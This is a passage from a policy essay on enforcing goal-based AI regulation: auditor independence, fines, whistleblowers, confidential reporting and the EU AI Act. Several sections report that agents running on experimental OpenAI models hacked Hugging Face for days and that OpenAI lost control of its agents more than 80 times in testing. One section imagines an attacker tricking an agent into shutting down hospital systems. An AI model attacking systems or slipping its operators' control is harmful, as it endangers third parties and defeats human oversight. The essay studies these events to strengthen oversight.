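The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations relative to plants under the old system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the researchers' own network, reports this as a 28% reduction. The size of this effect is less certain than that of the effect on honesty, because it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if a few extreme readings are capped. The dirtiest plants accounted for the improvement, and the share of readings within the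 legal limits barely changed.

The board's penalties probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% where it exceeded ten times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly at plants that were likely to be penalised.

Increasing government inspections had less effect. In a parallel experiment, the researchers raised the number of official inspections from about two to about four per plant each year. According to preliminary results in their report to their funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the board cited more plants for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers' explanation is that several steps still separated an inspection from a penalty.

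The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. The auditors' pollution readings jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, an assigned auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings, and if plants chose their own auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. The new system didn't lead significantly more plants to file audits, and each year roughly three in ten plants in the study filed none.

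In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the plant nor an official can influence the choice. The plant pays a fixed price. Copying this reform would be cheap, since the companies still pay for the audits.

### How America audits company accounts

American law lets companies go on paying their financial auditors but adds supervisors. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding huge debts, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Under the Act, the work is divided roughly as follows:

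1. Managers design internal controls, such as a rule that nobody may both approve a payment and send it. Each year they report on whether the controls work.
2. At larger companies, an outside auditor tests the controls and gives its own opinion.
3. A committee of independent directors hires the auditor and receives its findings.
4. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the audit firms, every year for the largest and at least every three years for the others.

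The Act lets each company choose its own controls, much as goal-based regulation would let a developer choose its safeguards. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, told Congress that companies should also have to change audit firms periodically to reduce the conflict of interest, but the Act doesn't require it. Gujarat's experience suggests that rotation alone might not have achieved much.

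The PCAOB's inspectors call an audit seriously deficient if the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, report these rates for the six largest firms:

| Audit firm | Deficient in 2023 | Deficient in 2024 | Deficient in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
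| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

These figures probably overstate the problem, because inspectors mostly choose audits that look risky. A deficiency also doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong, as PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte. Still, PCAOB reported a deficiency rate of 39% for all the firms it inspected in 2024, more than 20 years after the Act. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

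The improvement at the four largest firms, from 20% to 8% in a year, may be real. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests that the PCAOB may instead have become a laxer inspector. The SEC had recently replaced all but one of the PCAOB's members, cut its budget sharply and made it reduce its staff. If the trend since 2022 had continued, the four firms' combined rate would have been about 17%. The dates on the four firms' reports were also spread over nine weeks, whereas the previous year's reports all had the same date. That might mean some firms had persuaded the PCAOB or the SEC to remove findings.

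The CLS Blue Sky Blog admits that this is speculation, and outsiders can't check it because the Act keeps draft findings confidential. The number of companies that have to correct their accounts may eventually show whether audits improved. An AI authority that inspected auditors should expect the same suspicion. It could at least publish how many draft findings it dropped each year and why.

Evidence on the Act's costs and benefits is also thin. The US Government Accountability Office's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) found that compliance costs more at larger companies but is more burdensome for smaller ones. Congress has exempted many smaller and newer companies from having an outside auditor check their controls, but their managers must still report on them.

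GAO also looked at 100 cases from 2022 and 2023 in which companies had to correct their accounts. Of the exempt companies, 73% reported both ineffective controls and serious weaknesses in them, compared with 59% of the companies required to have the auditor's check. This is weak evidence that the check helps. The gap could easily have arisen by chance among 100 companies, GAO warns against generalising from the sample, and younger companies might have worse controls anyway.

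### Accounts and AI models

Several features of financial auditing would suit AI. The people who design the controls know the business, an outsider can find a weak control before money goes missing, and somebody checks the auditors.

Financial and AI auditing differ most in their standards. Accountants have detailed rules on when a company may count a sale as revenue, and auditors have rules on how much evidence they need. A PCAOB inspector can therefore show that an audit firm should have tested a company's stock records and didn't. AI has few such settled rules. If an auditor accepted the threshold of 40 hacking challenges and an inspector would have preferred 20, neither could show that the other was wrong. A deficiency rate for AI auditors might then mostly reflect differences of opinion between inspectors and auditors.

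Financial auditors can collect evidence from outsiders, for instance by asking a bank to confirm a balance. Nearly all the evidence about an unreleased model belongs to the developer, so an AI auditor depends much more on the completeness of the developer's records and on access to the model.

The Gujarat reforms also depended on agreed measurements: two engineers using the same equipment at the same chimney a few days apart should get similar readings. An authority could do the same for AI tests by having a second team repeat a random fifth of them on the same version of the model, and could pay auditors partly for accuracy. But if auditors earned a bonus for correctly judging whether a safety plan is good enough, it would mostly reward them for guessing the second team's opinion. Re-checks could therefore begin immediately for conformity audits and repeatable tests, but adequacy audits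 need clearer goals first.

The number of audit firms and potential clients also matters. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked on the plants in the study's first year. If there are only five frontier developers, an audit firm that offends one of them risks losing a fifth of its potential clients.

### Three designs for AI

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose private regulators that the government licenses and that companies must hire. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would make private oversight optional and give developers that accept it protection from some lawsuits. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026) would have the government examine developers itself and allow private verifiers only as a supplement. The table compares these three proposals with the arrangements already described.

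| Arrangement | Who appoints the auditor | Who pays | Who can remove the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The plant, or the pollution board for false reports |
| Gujarat, experiment | The researchers, at random | A central fund | The pollution board, but not the plant |
| US company accounts | A committee of the company's independent directors | The company | The same committee, or the PCAOB for misconduct |
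| Hadfield and Clark | The company, from a licensed list | The company | The company by switching, or the government by revoking the licence |
| Ball | The developer, if it opts in | Presumably the developer | The developer by leaving, or the government by revoking the licence |
| ARI | The government at first; later the developer and the government could choose one verifier each | The government for its own examiners; developers for private verifiers, through a fund the regulator runs | The government |

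Hadfield and Clark propose **licensed private regulators**. A government would set an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that showed their methods could achieve it. Every car maker would have to hire one. The regulator would do much more than an auditor, because it could write detailed rules, monitor data from the cars and collect fines. Hadfield and Clark think elected governments should choose the values but are bad at inventing the technology to enforce them. Competition would reward private regulators that invented better methods. Clark co-founded Anthropic, an AI developer that such a regulator would oversee.

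Private regulators could win clients by being lenient. In a 2023 version of the paper, Hadfield and Clark reply that regulators should compete on cost and efficiency but not on results, because the government would check whether each one achieved the required outcome and could suspend or revoke its licence. Competitors would also have a reason to report cheating. The government might have to watch only five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that governments may neglect to supervise the regulators, and cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the oversight of Boeing as warnings.

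Their reply is persuasive for car accidents, which are common enough to count, but much weaker for rare disasters. Suppose a lax regulator let the annual chance of a catastrophe rise from one in 1,000 to one in 100. It would still have a 90% chance of going ten years without one, and its clients would have saved money throughout. Hadfield and Clark also concede that competition may fail where only two or three companies develop a type of AI. Their plan therefore seems better suited to hiring tools, cars and banking than to frontier models.

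**Protection from lawsuits.** Ball proposes that a government commission license several private bodies, each with its own technical standards. A developer that joined one would undergo an audit every year. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's model could not sue the developer for damages unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The developer would still be liable for harm from its own use of its models, and under other laws, such as civil rights laws. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, an organisation that explores policies of this kind.

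The argument for the trade is that courts are poorly suited to setting safety standards. Judges and juries would have to settle questions that divide experts, and the facts of whichever lawsuit came first would shape the rules. On Hyperdimensional, Ball adds that fear of lawsuits can make a developer keep quiet about an unlikely danger that would be expensive to prevent.

Developers might all join the most lenient body. To deter this, Ball proposes that the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, and every developer under that body would then lose its protection. In Ball's example, a private body secretly agrees to overlook a developer's weak defences, and attackers steal the data of hundreds of millions of users. The body loses its licence, and a second developer that did nothing wrong loses its protection until it finds a new body. Careful developers would therefore have a reason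 to avoid a body with a bad reputation.

The mechanism is clever, but the penalty depends on the commission discovering the negligence, and Ball's example begins after the harm has occurred. Revocation also becomes harder the more developers a body covers. If every frontier developer had joined the same lenient body, revoking its licence would expose the whole industry to lawsuits at once, and the commission would face enormous pressure not to revoke it. Ball calls the mechanism "blunt" and would reserve it for serious misconduct. Routine laxity would need a lesser penalty, such as a fine on the private body.

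One reader of Hyperdimensional also argued that developers need to fear bad outcomes, because no list of standards will cover every risk. Another doubted that any existing safety assessment was good enough to justify a certificate. Ball suggests compromises, such as ending the protection when damage exceeds $500 million, or only presuming that a certified developer took reasonable care and letting victims prove otherwise. The second seems better, because it would reward developers for being audited without treating the audit as conclusive. Neither would deal with developers that don't seek certification, and those with the weakest practices might have the most reason not to.

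**Government examiners first.** ARI starts from the view that "no healthy IVO market exists today", where an IVO is an independent verification organisation, meaning a private auditor. It would cover developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Government teams would test the models, while others examined the developer's practices, much as Federal Reserve staff continuously supervise the largest banks. Private verifiers could join in only after an official certified that enough qualified ones existed for a particular risk, such as cyberattacks:

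1. At first, the government does every examination.
2. Later, the government and one private verifier each examine the developer, which chooses the verifier.
3. Eventually, two private verifiers examine it. The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other.

Even in the last stage, the government would do some of the examinations for each risk, so that its staff kept their skills and could check the verifiers' work. It would always decide for itself whether a developer's safety framework is adequate. Private verifiers would have to rotate, and the law would cap the share of its revenue that a verifier could earn from any one developer. A good result would not protect the developer from lawsuits, whereas under Ball's bargain it would.

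The pairing in the last stage is the best part of the design. If the verifiers that developers choose keep finding fewer problems than those the government assigns, the difference measures the bias, as the re-checks did in Gujarat. ARI proposes that any marked disagreement trigger a review. The data would accumulate slowly, though, because five developers and ARI's five categories of risk would yield only 25 pairs in each round of examinations.

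The main objection is that the government may not have people who can do the work. ARI wants dedicated funding and special authority over hiring and pay, perhaps through a national laboratory, and argues that the government is more likely to run short of capacity than of competence. That may be too optimistic, since too few people have the necessary skills yet and developers can pay them far more. Government examiners also depend on the government's continued interest in their work. ARI models its supervision of verifiers on the PCAOB, which shows how quickly a new administration can replace an inspector's leaders and cut its budget. Congress could make this harder by funding the examiners through a fixed levy on developers and giving their leaders long terms.

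### Too few auditors

All three designs need people who understand frontier models and don't depend on the companies that build them. Many of those people work for developers or own shares in them. Ball suggests making staff sell their shares, keeping recent industry employees off the private bodies' boards, and limiting the proportion of staff who come from the industry. ARI would restrict movement between examiners and developers in both directions. These rules would make auditors more independent but shrink the already small pool of qualified candidates.

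Verifiers would also find it hard to stay financially independent in a market with few developers. If the law barred them from earning more than 25% of their revenue from any one developer, a verifier with no other income would need at least four developers as clients. If there were only five developers, each of these verifiers would work for nearly all of them. Assigning verifiers at random would then achieve little, and a verifier could hardly avoid seeing the secrets of competing developers. Verifiers would need other income, such as from government contracts or from testing AI for banks and hospitals.

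A shortage of auditors is not a good reason to let developers keep choosing their own. Even if only three firms were qualified, an authority could assign them to developers, collect the fees and pay a small team to repeat some of the tests. The authority would have to accept fewer audits at first, and should start with the models that could do the most harm.

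## Enforcing goals and records

Suppose an auditor tells the authority that a developer released a model without running a promised test. The authority might send a letter, impose a fine or stop the release. The right response depends on what went wrong, because forgetting a test, faking its result and running a useless one are different faults.

### Five breaches

| Breach | What the authority must prove | Evidence from the record | Is punishment fair? |
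|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping no record | The law required the record, and it doesn't exist | Gaps in numbered tests; documents that mention the missing one | Yes, even if nobody was harmed |
| Keeping a false record | The record is wrong on an important point, and the developer knew or was careless | Raw logs, repeated tests, memos that contradict the record | Yes, and severely if the developer lied |
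| Departing from its own plan | What the plan required at the time, and that the developer did something else | The dated plan, the decision and the test results | Usually, unless the departure was safer |
| Having an inadequate plan | The plan would not reach the goal even if the developer followed it | Reasons for each threshold, rejected alternatives, objections, incidents | Only if the developer should have known, or ignored an order to fix it |
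| Missing the goal despite a sound plan | The result fell short, and the developer's system caused it | Incident reports and outcomes after release | Disputed |

A missing record is easy to prove, but the penalty for it has to be high enough to deter deletion. If the fine is $100,000 for losing a test result and $10 million for releasing a model that failed the test, a developer that released a failed model would save money by deleting the result. The authority can remove this incentive by presuming that a missing result was a failure unless the developer shows otherwise. Courts often draw a similar conclusion when someone destroys evidence.

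The difficulty with a false record is proving what the developer knew. A wrong score might come from fraud, a typing error or a faulty grading program. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses those that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. If a manager sincerely called a model safe without reading the test results, the statement would probably not be reasonable. Records of who received which results, and when, would help settle such a case.

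Departures from a plan are easy to prove only if the plan is clear. In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had since released several models without publishing any tiers (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says doesn't cover loss of control. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI never assigned the tiers or assigned them and kept them private. Failing to assess a danger would be much worse than failing to publish the assessment, and an authority could quickly find out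 which happened by reading the decision records.

Some departures from a developer's commitments make a model safer, for instance when the developer replaces a promised test with a better one. The law could allow such departures if the developer records its reasons beforehand and tells the authority.

Punishing a developer for an inadequate plan is harder to justify while experts disagree about what an adequate plan contains. The authority should normally begin by ordering a correction. A fine would be fair if the record showed that the developer's own engineers had pointed out the flaw and managers had ignored them.

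### When a careful developer causes harm

Suppose a developer tests an agent for months, two independent auditors accept its safety case, and a separate program monitors the agent in use. An attacker then uses a trick nobody had thought of to make the agent shut down a hospital's computers, and three patients die.

The argument for penalising the developer is that it did not achieve the result the law required. The developer also profited from the agent, while the patients bore the risk. A developer that pays for all the harm it causes has a reason to look for precautions that no regulator has thought of, and to consider whether to release the agent at all. If it pays only when it was careless, it can stop at the precautions a court would consider reasonable.

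The argument against a fine is that it expresses blame, and this developer did nothing blameworthy. A competitor that took the same precautions might escape a fine only because no attacker found the trick. Developers also have more reason to hide accidents if they expect to be fined no matter how careful they were.

The fairest answer is probably to separate compensation from punishment. The developer would compensate the victims and fix the fault, but the authority would not fine it. But once the trick is known, a developer that leaves its plan unchanged has an inadequate plan.

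Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires an accused employer to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. Under the same rule, an accused AI developer could use good records to clear itself and would struggle without them, which would give it a strong reason to keep them.

Developers will often claim that nobody could have prevented an accident. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November, says that talk of "rogue" AI obscures the fact that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and broke its own internal policies. If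 these allegations are true, OpenAI departed from its plan, and the plan may have been inadequate too.

### The incentive to promise little

A law that punishes developers only for breaking their own plans gives them a reason to promise less. A legislature may still choose such a law, because it is much easier to prove that a developer broke its plan than that the plan was inadequate. Suppose one developer promises 200 tests of each model and runs 180, while a competitor promises 10 and runs 10. The first developer knows far more about its model, but only it has broken the law. Its lawyers will advise it to promise fewer tests next year, or to change "will test" to "may test".

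California's law has this weakness. A large developer must follow its own framework, but the bill prescribes no particular standards, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The founder of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that the law basically calls for "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and honesty about it.

Publicity creates pressure in the opposite direction, since customers, employees and journalists can compare published plans. But competition can weaken those plans. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one developer lowers its standards, market incentives push others to follow. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, points to a clause in one version of Anthropic's policy that allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached,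 or came close to, a dangerous capability without adequate safeguards. The clause is understandable commercially, but it lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards.

One remedy is a law that sets minimum content for every plan, including actual thresholds. Ayobami suggests copying the stress tests that American banks undergo. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose for themselves which economic disasters to test against. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Reserve sets the scenarios, and each bank can use its own models to estimate how it would fare. An AI authority could similarly define the dangerous capabilities and leave developers to choose their safeguards.

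Another remedy is to review whether the plan is adequate before it takes effect. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed this in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), under the name "enforced self-regulation". Each company writes its own rules, a public agency approves them, and the company then breaks the law if it breaks its rules. But an agency may be reluctant to admit later that it approved a bad plan.

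The law also has to limit how developers weaken their plans. In California, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could apparently weaken a promise, release a model the next day and publish the justification weeks later. A better rule would require notice before the change, let the authority object, and apply the old plan to any model already in training. A complete ban on weakening plans would backfire, because developers would promise even less at the start.

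Finally, developers could label some promises as aims beyond the legal minimum. A developer that missed one would have to publicly explain why, but would not pay a fine. This would protect the developer that ran 180 of the 200 tests it promised, provided 180 was above the minimum.

### How large a fine must be

A company that cares only about money will break a rule if it expects to gain more than it loses. To deter it, the penalty must satisfy

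*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the probability of detection, *F* the penalty and *G* the gain from breaking the rule.

Suppose a test programme costs $5 million, and the authority has a 10% chance of discovering that a developer skipped it. A $1 million fine then costs the developer $100,000 on average, so it still saves $4.9 million by skipping the tests. The fine would have to exceed $50 million to deter the developer.

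| Chance of detection | Fine needed to deter skipping a $5 million programme |
|---|---|
| 1% | More than $500 million |
| 10% | More than $50 million |
| 50% | More than $10 million |
| 100% | More than $5 million |

A $1 million fine would not be enough even if the authority caught every offender. California's legislators cut the maximum fine in their bill from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have made violations easier to detect.

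The maximum penalty depends on how the authority counts violations. If skipping the whole programme is one violation, the authority can impose at most $1 million. If each of 60 skipped tests is a separate violation, it can impose $60 million, which is just enough to deter the developer at a 10% chance of detection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that in California it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of a developer's own framework.

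The developer may also gain more from releasing its model earlier than from saving the cost of the tests. If skipping them lets it release the model two months earlier and earn an extra $200 million, the fine would have to exceed $2.05 billion to deter this. A penalty linked to the company's gain or revenue would adapt to such cases better than a fixed maximum. The authority must also prove the breaches it detects, and if it can prove only half of them, the necessary fine doubles.

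Nobody knows the real chance of detection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that outside checks on whether developers follow their frameworks are still limited, partly because little information is public and no standardised external audits exist. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of the California law, says the state will need to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

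Detecting more violations is often better than raising the fine, since courts may hesitate to impose $500 million for a missing test. The formula also leaves out conscience, reputation and the fear of lawsuits, which presumably explain why many companies obey rules with small fines. It is therefore most useful for identifying penalties that are plainly too low.

### Graduated enforcement

Ayres and Braithwaite are best known for the enforcement pyramid. A regulator starts with persuasion, moves to harsher measures only if the company doesn't respond, and relaxes them when the company cooperates. The pyramid is wide at the bottom because most cases should be resolved by persuasion.

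Take the developer that adds safeguards only when a model solves 40 of 50 hacking challenges. The authority could proceed as follows:

1. *Advice:* it explains why the threshold is too lax and asks for a new one.
2. *Correction order:* it sets a binding deadline.
3. *Fine:* it charges the developer for every day after the deadline.
4. *Halt:* it forbids the developer to release any model until the threshold is fixed.

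Advice costs little, and many companies will fix a problem once someone points it out. Punishing an honest mistake can make staff defensive, so that they tell the next auditor less. But advice also works because the company knows a penalty could follow. A regulator that has only a drastic penalty may never dare to use it, and companies will realise this. Having measures between advice and the drastic penalty makes the threat believable.

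The method works best when a regulator deals with the same companies repeatedly, which suits an industry with a handful of frontier developers. However, these developers release models every few months, so a process that took a year to reach an order to halt would be too slow. The regulator should also count violations by company, or enforcement would start again with advice for every new model. It should impose a heavy penalty immediately for deliberate falsification, because advice depends on trusting what the company reports.

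California had few of these steps available after the Hugging Face attack. The state said the attack did not meet the threshold for reporting an incident under its AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The attorney general opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). The lawsuit followed on 16 November, four months after the attack, and relies on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance.

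CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the suit also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. The company allegedly supplied little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. An authority with a clear right to read the compliance record and order corrections might have acted within days.

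### Irreversible harm

Graduated enforcement depends on the developer getting a second chance, but if a thief copies a model's weights, or the developer publishes them, no order can retrieve every copy.

Fines also deter less when the harm is greater than everything the company owns. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion takes a one in 1,000 risk of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is only $100 million. It therefore has a financial reason to spend only a tenth of what eliminating the risk would be worth.

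The authority should be able to act before release if the developer's evidence falls short of the confidence that the goal requires and the harm would be permanent or too large for the developer to pay for. A 30-day pause for further checks usually burdens a developer less than a large fine, so reasonable suspicion might justify it. Mistaken pauses would still delay useful products. The authority should have to give its reasons, and the pause should lapse unless renewed.

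An authority that acts before a model is released may still act too late. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models, and according to the California Attorney General, OpenAI claims it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face. An authority therefore needs the power to stop internal use and training as well. Ayobami would require developers to pause work on a model about to reach the highest risk level until they had suitable safeguards.

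### Whistleblowers

An employee may know about a skipped test that no auditor would find. If whistleblowers raised the chance of detection from 10% to 40%, the fine needed to deter a developer from skipping the $5 million programme would fall from $50 million to $12.5 million.

Whistleblower protection has to cover the people likely to notice a breach. The California Legislature gave its new protections only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and late amendments excluded contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises these limits. Other employees can still use the state's general whistleblower law, but a tester on a short contract may have much less protection.

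The scope of whistleblower protection also matters. California protects employees who report violations of its AI law or specific, substantial dangers from catastrophic risks. An employee who thinks the company's threshold is too lax but can't identify a specific danger may have no protection, since an inadequate plan does not violate the law. Treating an inadequate plan as a breach would close this gap.

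California's rule on proof is more generous to employees. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Ayres and Braithwaite would go further and require a company's compliance staff to tell the agency whenever managers overrule them. Reporting would then be a routine part of the job and take less courage.

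### Confidential reports

Developers will object that regulators are making them give away their secrets, but this objection is much weaker when only the authority sees the information. xAI raised it in December 2025, when it sued to block a separate California law on training data, which it called a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025).

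*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sharing different kinds of information with different recipients. Only governments would receive details of how developers train their models. Information about risks, safeguards and incidents, including near misses, would also go to independent experts, and to other developers only if they contributed reports of their own.

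Confidentiality makes it harder for the public to judge whether the authority is doing its job. The authority could at least publish how many reports it received, how long it took to respond and how many corrections it ordered. A developer's right to black out secrets in public documents should not extend to the copies it gives the authority.

### Candid records in court

Candid records can also become evidence in lawsuits. Fischer reports in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks* that Florida's attorney general accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings. The California Attorney General says OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that figure is now in the California complaint. Other developers may decide to count such incidents less carefully.

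The case for legal protection is that regulators learn more when people can admit mistakes safely. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA system can usually avoid a penalty for it. US law also keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, so that investigators can concentrate on causes.

The argument against protecting these reports is that victims may have no other way to prove what a developer knew. A company could also put every embarrassing fact in a protected report and then claim that nobody may use those facts in court. Legal privilege already gives companies some incentive to try this, although it protects confidential legal advice and not the underlying facts.

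It seems best to protect only a developer's reports of near misses and its analyses of what went wrong. The law could make these inadmissible in private lawsuits, because they are the documents a company can most easily avoid writing. Victims could still use test results, logs and release decisions, since the law requires developers to keep them anyway. The authority could use all of these records, and a developer that reported a danger and then failed to fix it would lose the protection.

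The authority could also reduce fines for developers that report their own breaches. With a $50 million fine and a 10% chance of detection, staying silent costs a developer $5 million on average, so reporting the breach has to cost less than that. But a developer that skipped the $5 million test programme, reported it and paid a $2 million fine would still save $3 million. The US Environmental Protection Agency addresses this by waiving much of the penalty for companies that promptly disclose and correct a violation, while keeping the right to recover what they gained from it. An AI authority could likewise make the developer run the skipped tests and give up any profit from the early release.

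## How the European Union and the United Kingdom apply the model

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains all five parts of goal-based regulation, but their strength varies with the kind of AI. The Act bans a few practices and places light duties, or none, on most AI systems. Its heavier duties apply to high-risk systems and to general-purpose models with systemic risk. High-risk systems are those for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, lending, education and policing, and those that serve as safety components in regulated products such as medical devices. General-purpose models with systemic risk are roughly the models that frontier developers train. The United Kingdom has no general AI statute and leaves AI to its existing regulators.

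### Goals for high-risk systems

Under the Act as adopted (reproduced in AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024), a company that develops a tool for ranking job applicants must reduce the tool's risks until what remains is "judged to be acceptable". It must also use sufficiently representative data, examine the data for bias, make sure a person can oversee the tool, and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

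These principles are broad, and the Act sets no maximum error rate or minimum impact ratio, so the developer largely decides what is acceptable. But the developer must test the tool against metrics and thresholds it defined beforehand, so it can't lawfully choose a threshold to fit the results.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, set a more definite goal that took effect on 2 December 2026. If an AI system can foreseeably and reproducibly make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, its developer may sell it only with reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent such output. The legislators mention cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output, but leave the choice to the developer. The harm is much clearer than in the hiring example,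 but the word "reliably" does not set a tolerated failure rate.

### Technical file, logs and quality management

The developer of the hiring tool must write a technical file before selling the tool and keep it up to date. The file describes the main design choices, the reasons and assumptions behind them, and any trade-offs. It also contains test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. An auditor could learn much from this file about why the developer built the tool this way.

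The tool must also log events automatically while it runs. Finally, the developer needs a quality-management system, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 17* describes as written policies, procedures and instructions covering testing, data, incident reports and record-keeping, among other things. This requirement is management-based, as is most of the Act's detail on high-risk systems.

According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers*, the developer must keep the technical file and the quality-management documents for 10 years but the logs for only six months or so. Six months is a minimum, and some uses may require longer. An applicant who sues a year after a rejection might find that the developer has kept its plans but deleted the logs showing what the tool did. The retention period for logs should at least match the time limit for bringing a claim.

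The Act handles exemptions better than New York City's hiring law does. A developer that thinks its tool is exempt from the high-risk rules, despite its listed use, must document its reasons before selling the tool and register it in an EU database. National authorities can ask for the reasons. Public bodies that enforce equality law can also obtain the documents that developers keep under the Act, by asking the authority that supervises the tool.

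### Who assesses the system

For most listed uses, including hiring, the developer assesses its own system. DATUREX's *Annex VI* reproduces the procedure:

1. The developer checks that its quality-management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines the technical file to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements for high-risk systems.
3. It checks that the design process and the monitoring after sale match the file.

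The second step resembles an adequacy audit, and the other two resemble conformity audits. But no outsider takes part, so a developer with a lax threshold would presumably approve it again.

Some systems need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved to assess products. Developers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, can choose self-assessment instead only if they have fully applied approved standards, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*. The Commission, the EU's executive, can extend outside assessment to the other listed uses. It must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether enough notified bodies exist, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*.

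A developer normally picks its own notified body, which creates the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment addressed. The 2026 amendments remove this choice when a high-risk system needs outside assessment and its developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. The Commission then appoints the notified body and can replace it immediately for poor work, though the developer still pays. This arrangement is promising but covers very few systems.

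### How standards bring the methods back

A developer may ask what counts as "sufficiently representative". The answers to such questions are supposed to be in harmonised standards, which the Commission requests from the European standards organisations, mainly CEN and CENELEC. The experts on their committees come from national standards bodies, and many are company employees. If the Commission accepts a finished standard, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A developer that follows a cited standard is then presumed to conform to the requirements that the standard covers.

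Standards are voluntary, and a developer may use another method if it can show that the method works. Many will still follow the standard because it is legally safer and needs less explanation. The standards therefore bring back the detailed steps that the legislature left out of the Act, and unelected experts choose most of those steps.

The first draft standard for the AI Act appeared on 30 October 2025. According to CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, it turns the Act's article on quality management into specific controls that companies can implement and audit. This would help auditors, who otherwise have little to compare a developer's system with. But because the draft covers how a company organises its work, an auditor could find every control in place at a company whose tool is unfair.

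A bad standard could be especially harmful because developers that follow a standard in full can sometimes also avoid outside assessment. If the standard for face recognition had a flaw like the one in England's Class 0 fire rating, the developers relying on it most would be those that no notified body had examined. Authorities could still order changes to a system that complies with the Act but presents a risk.

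### Late standards and new dates

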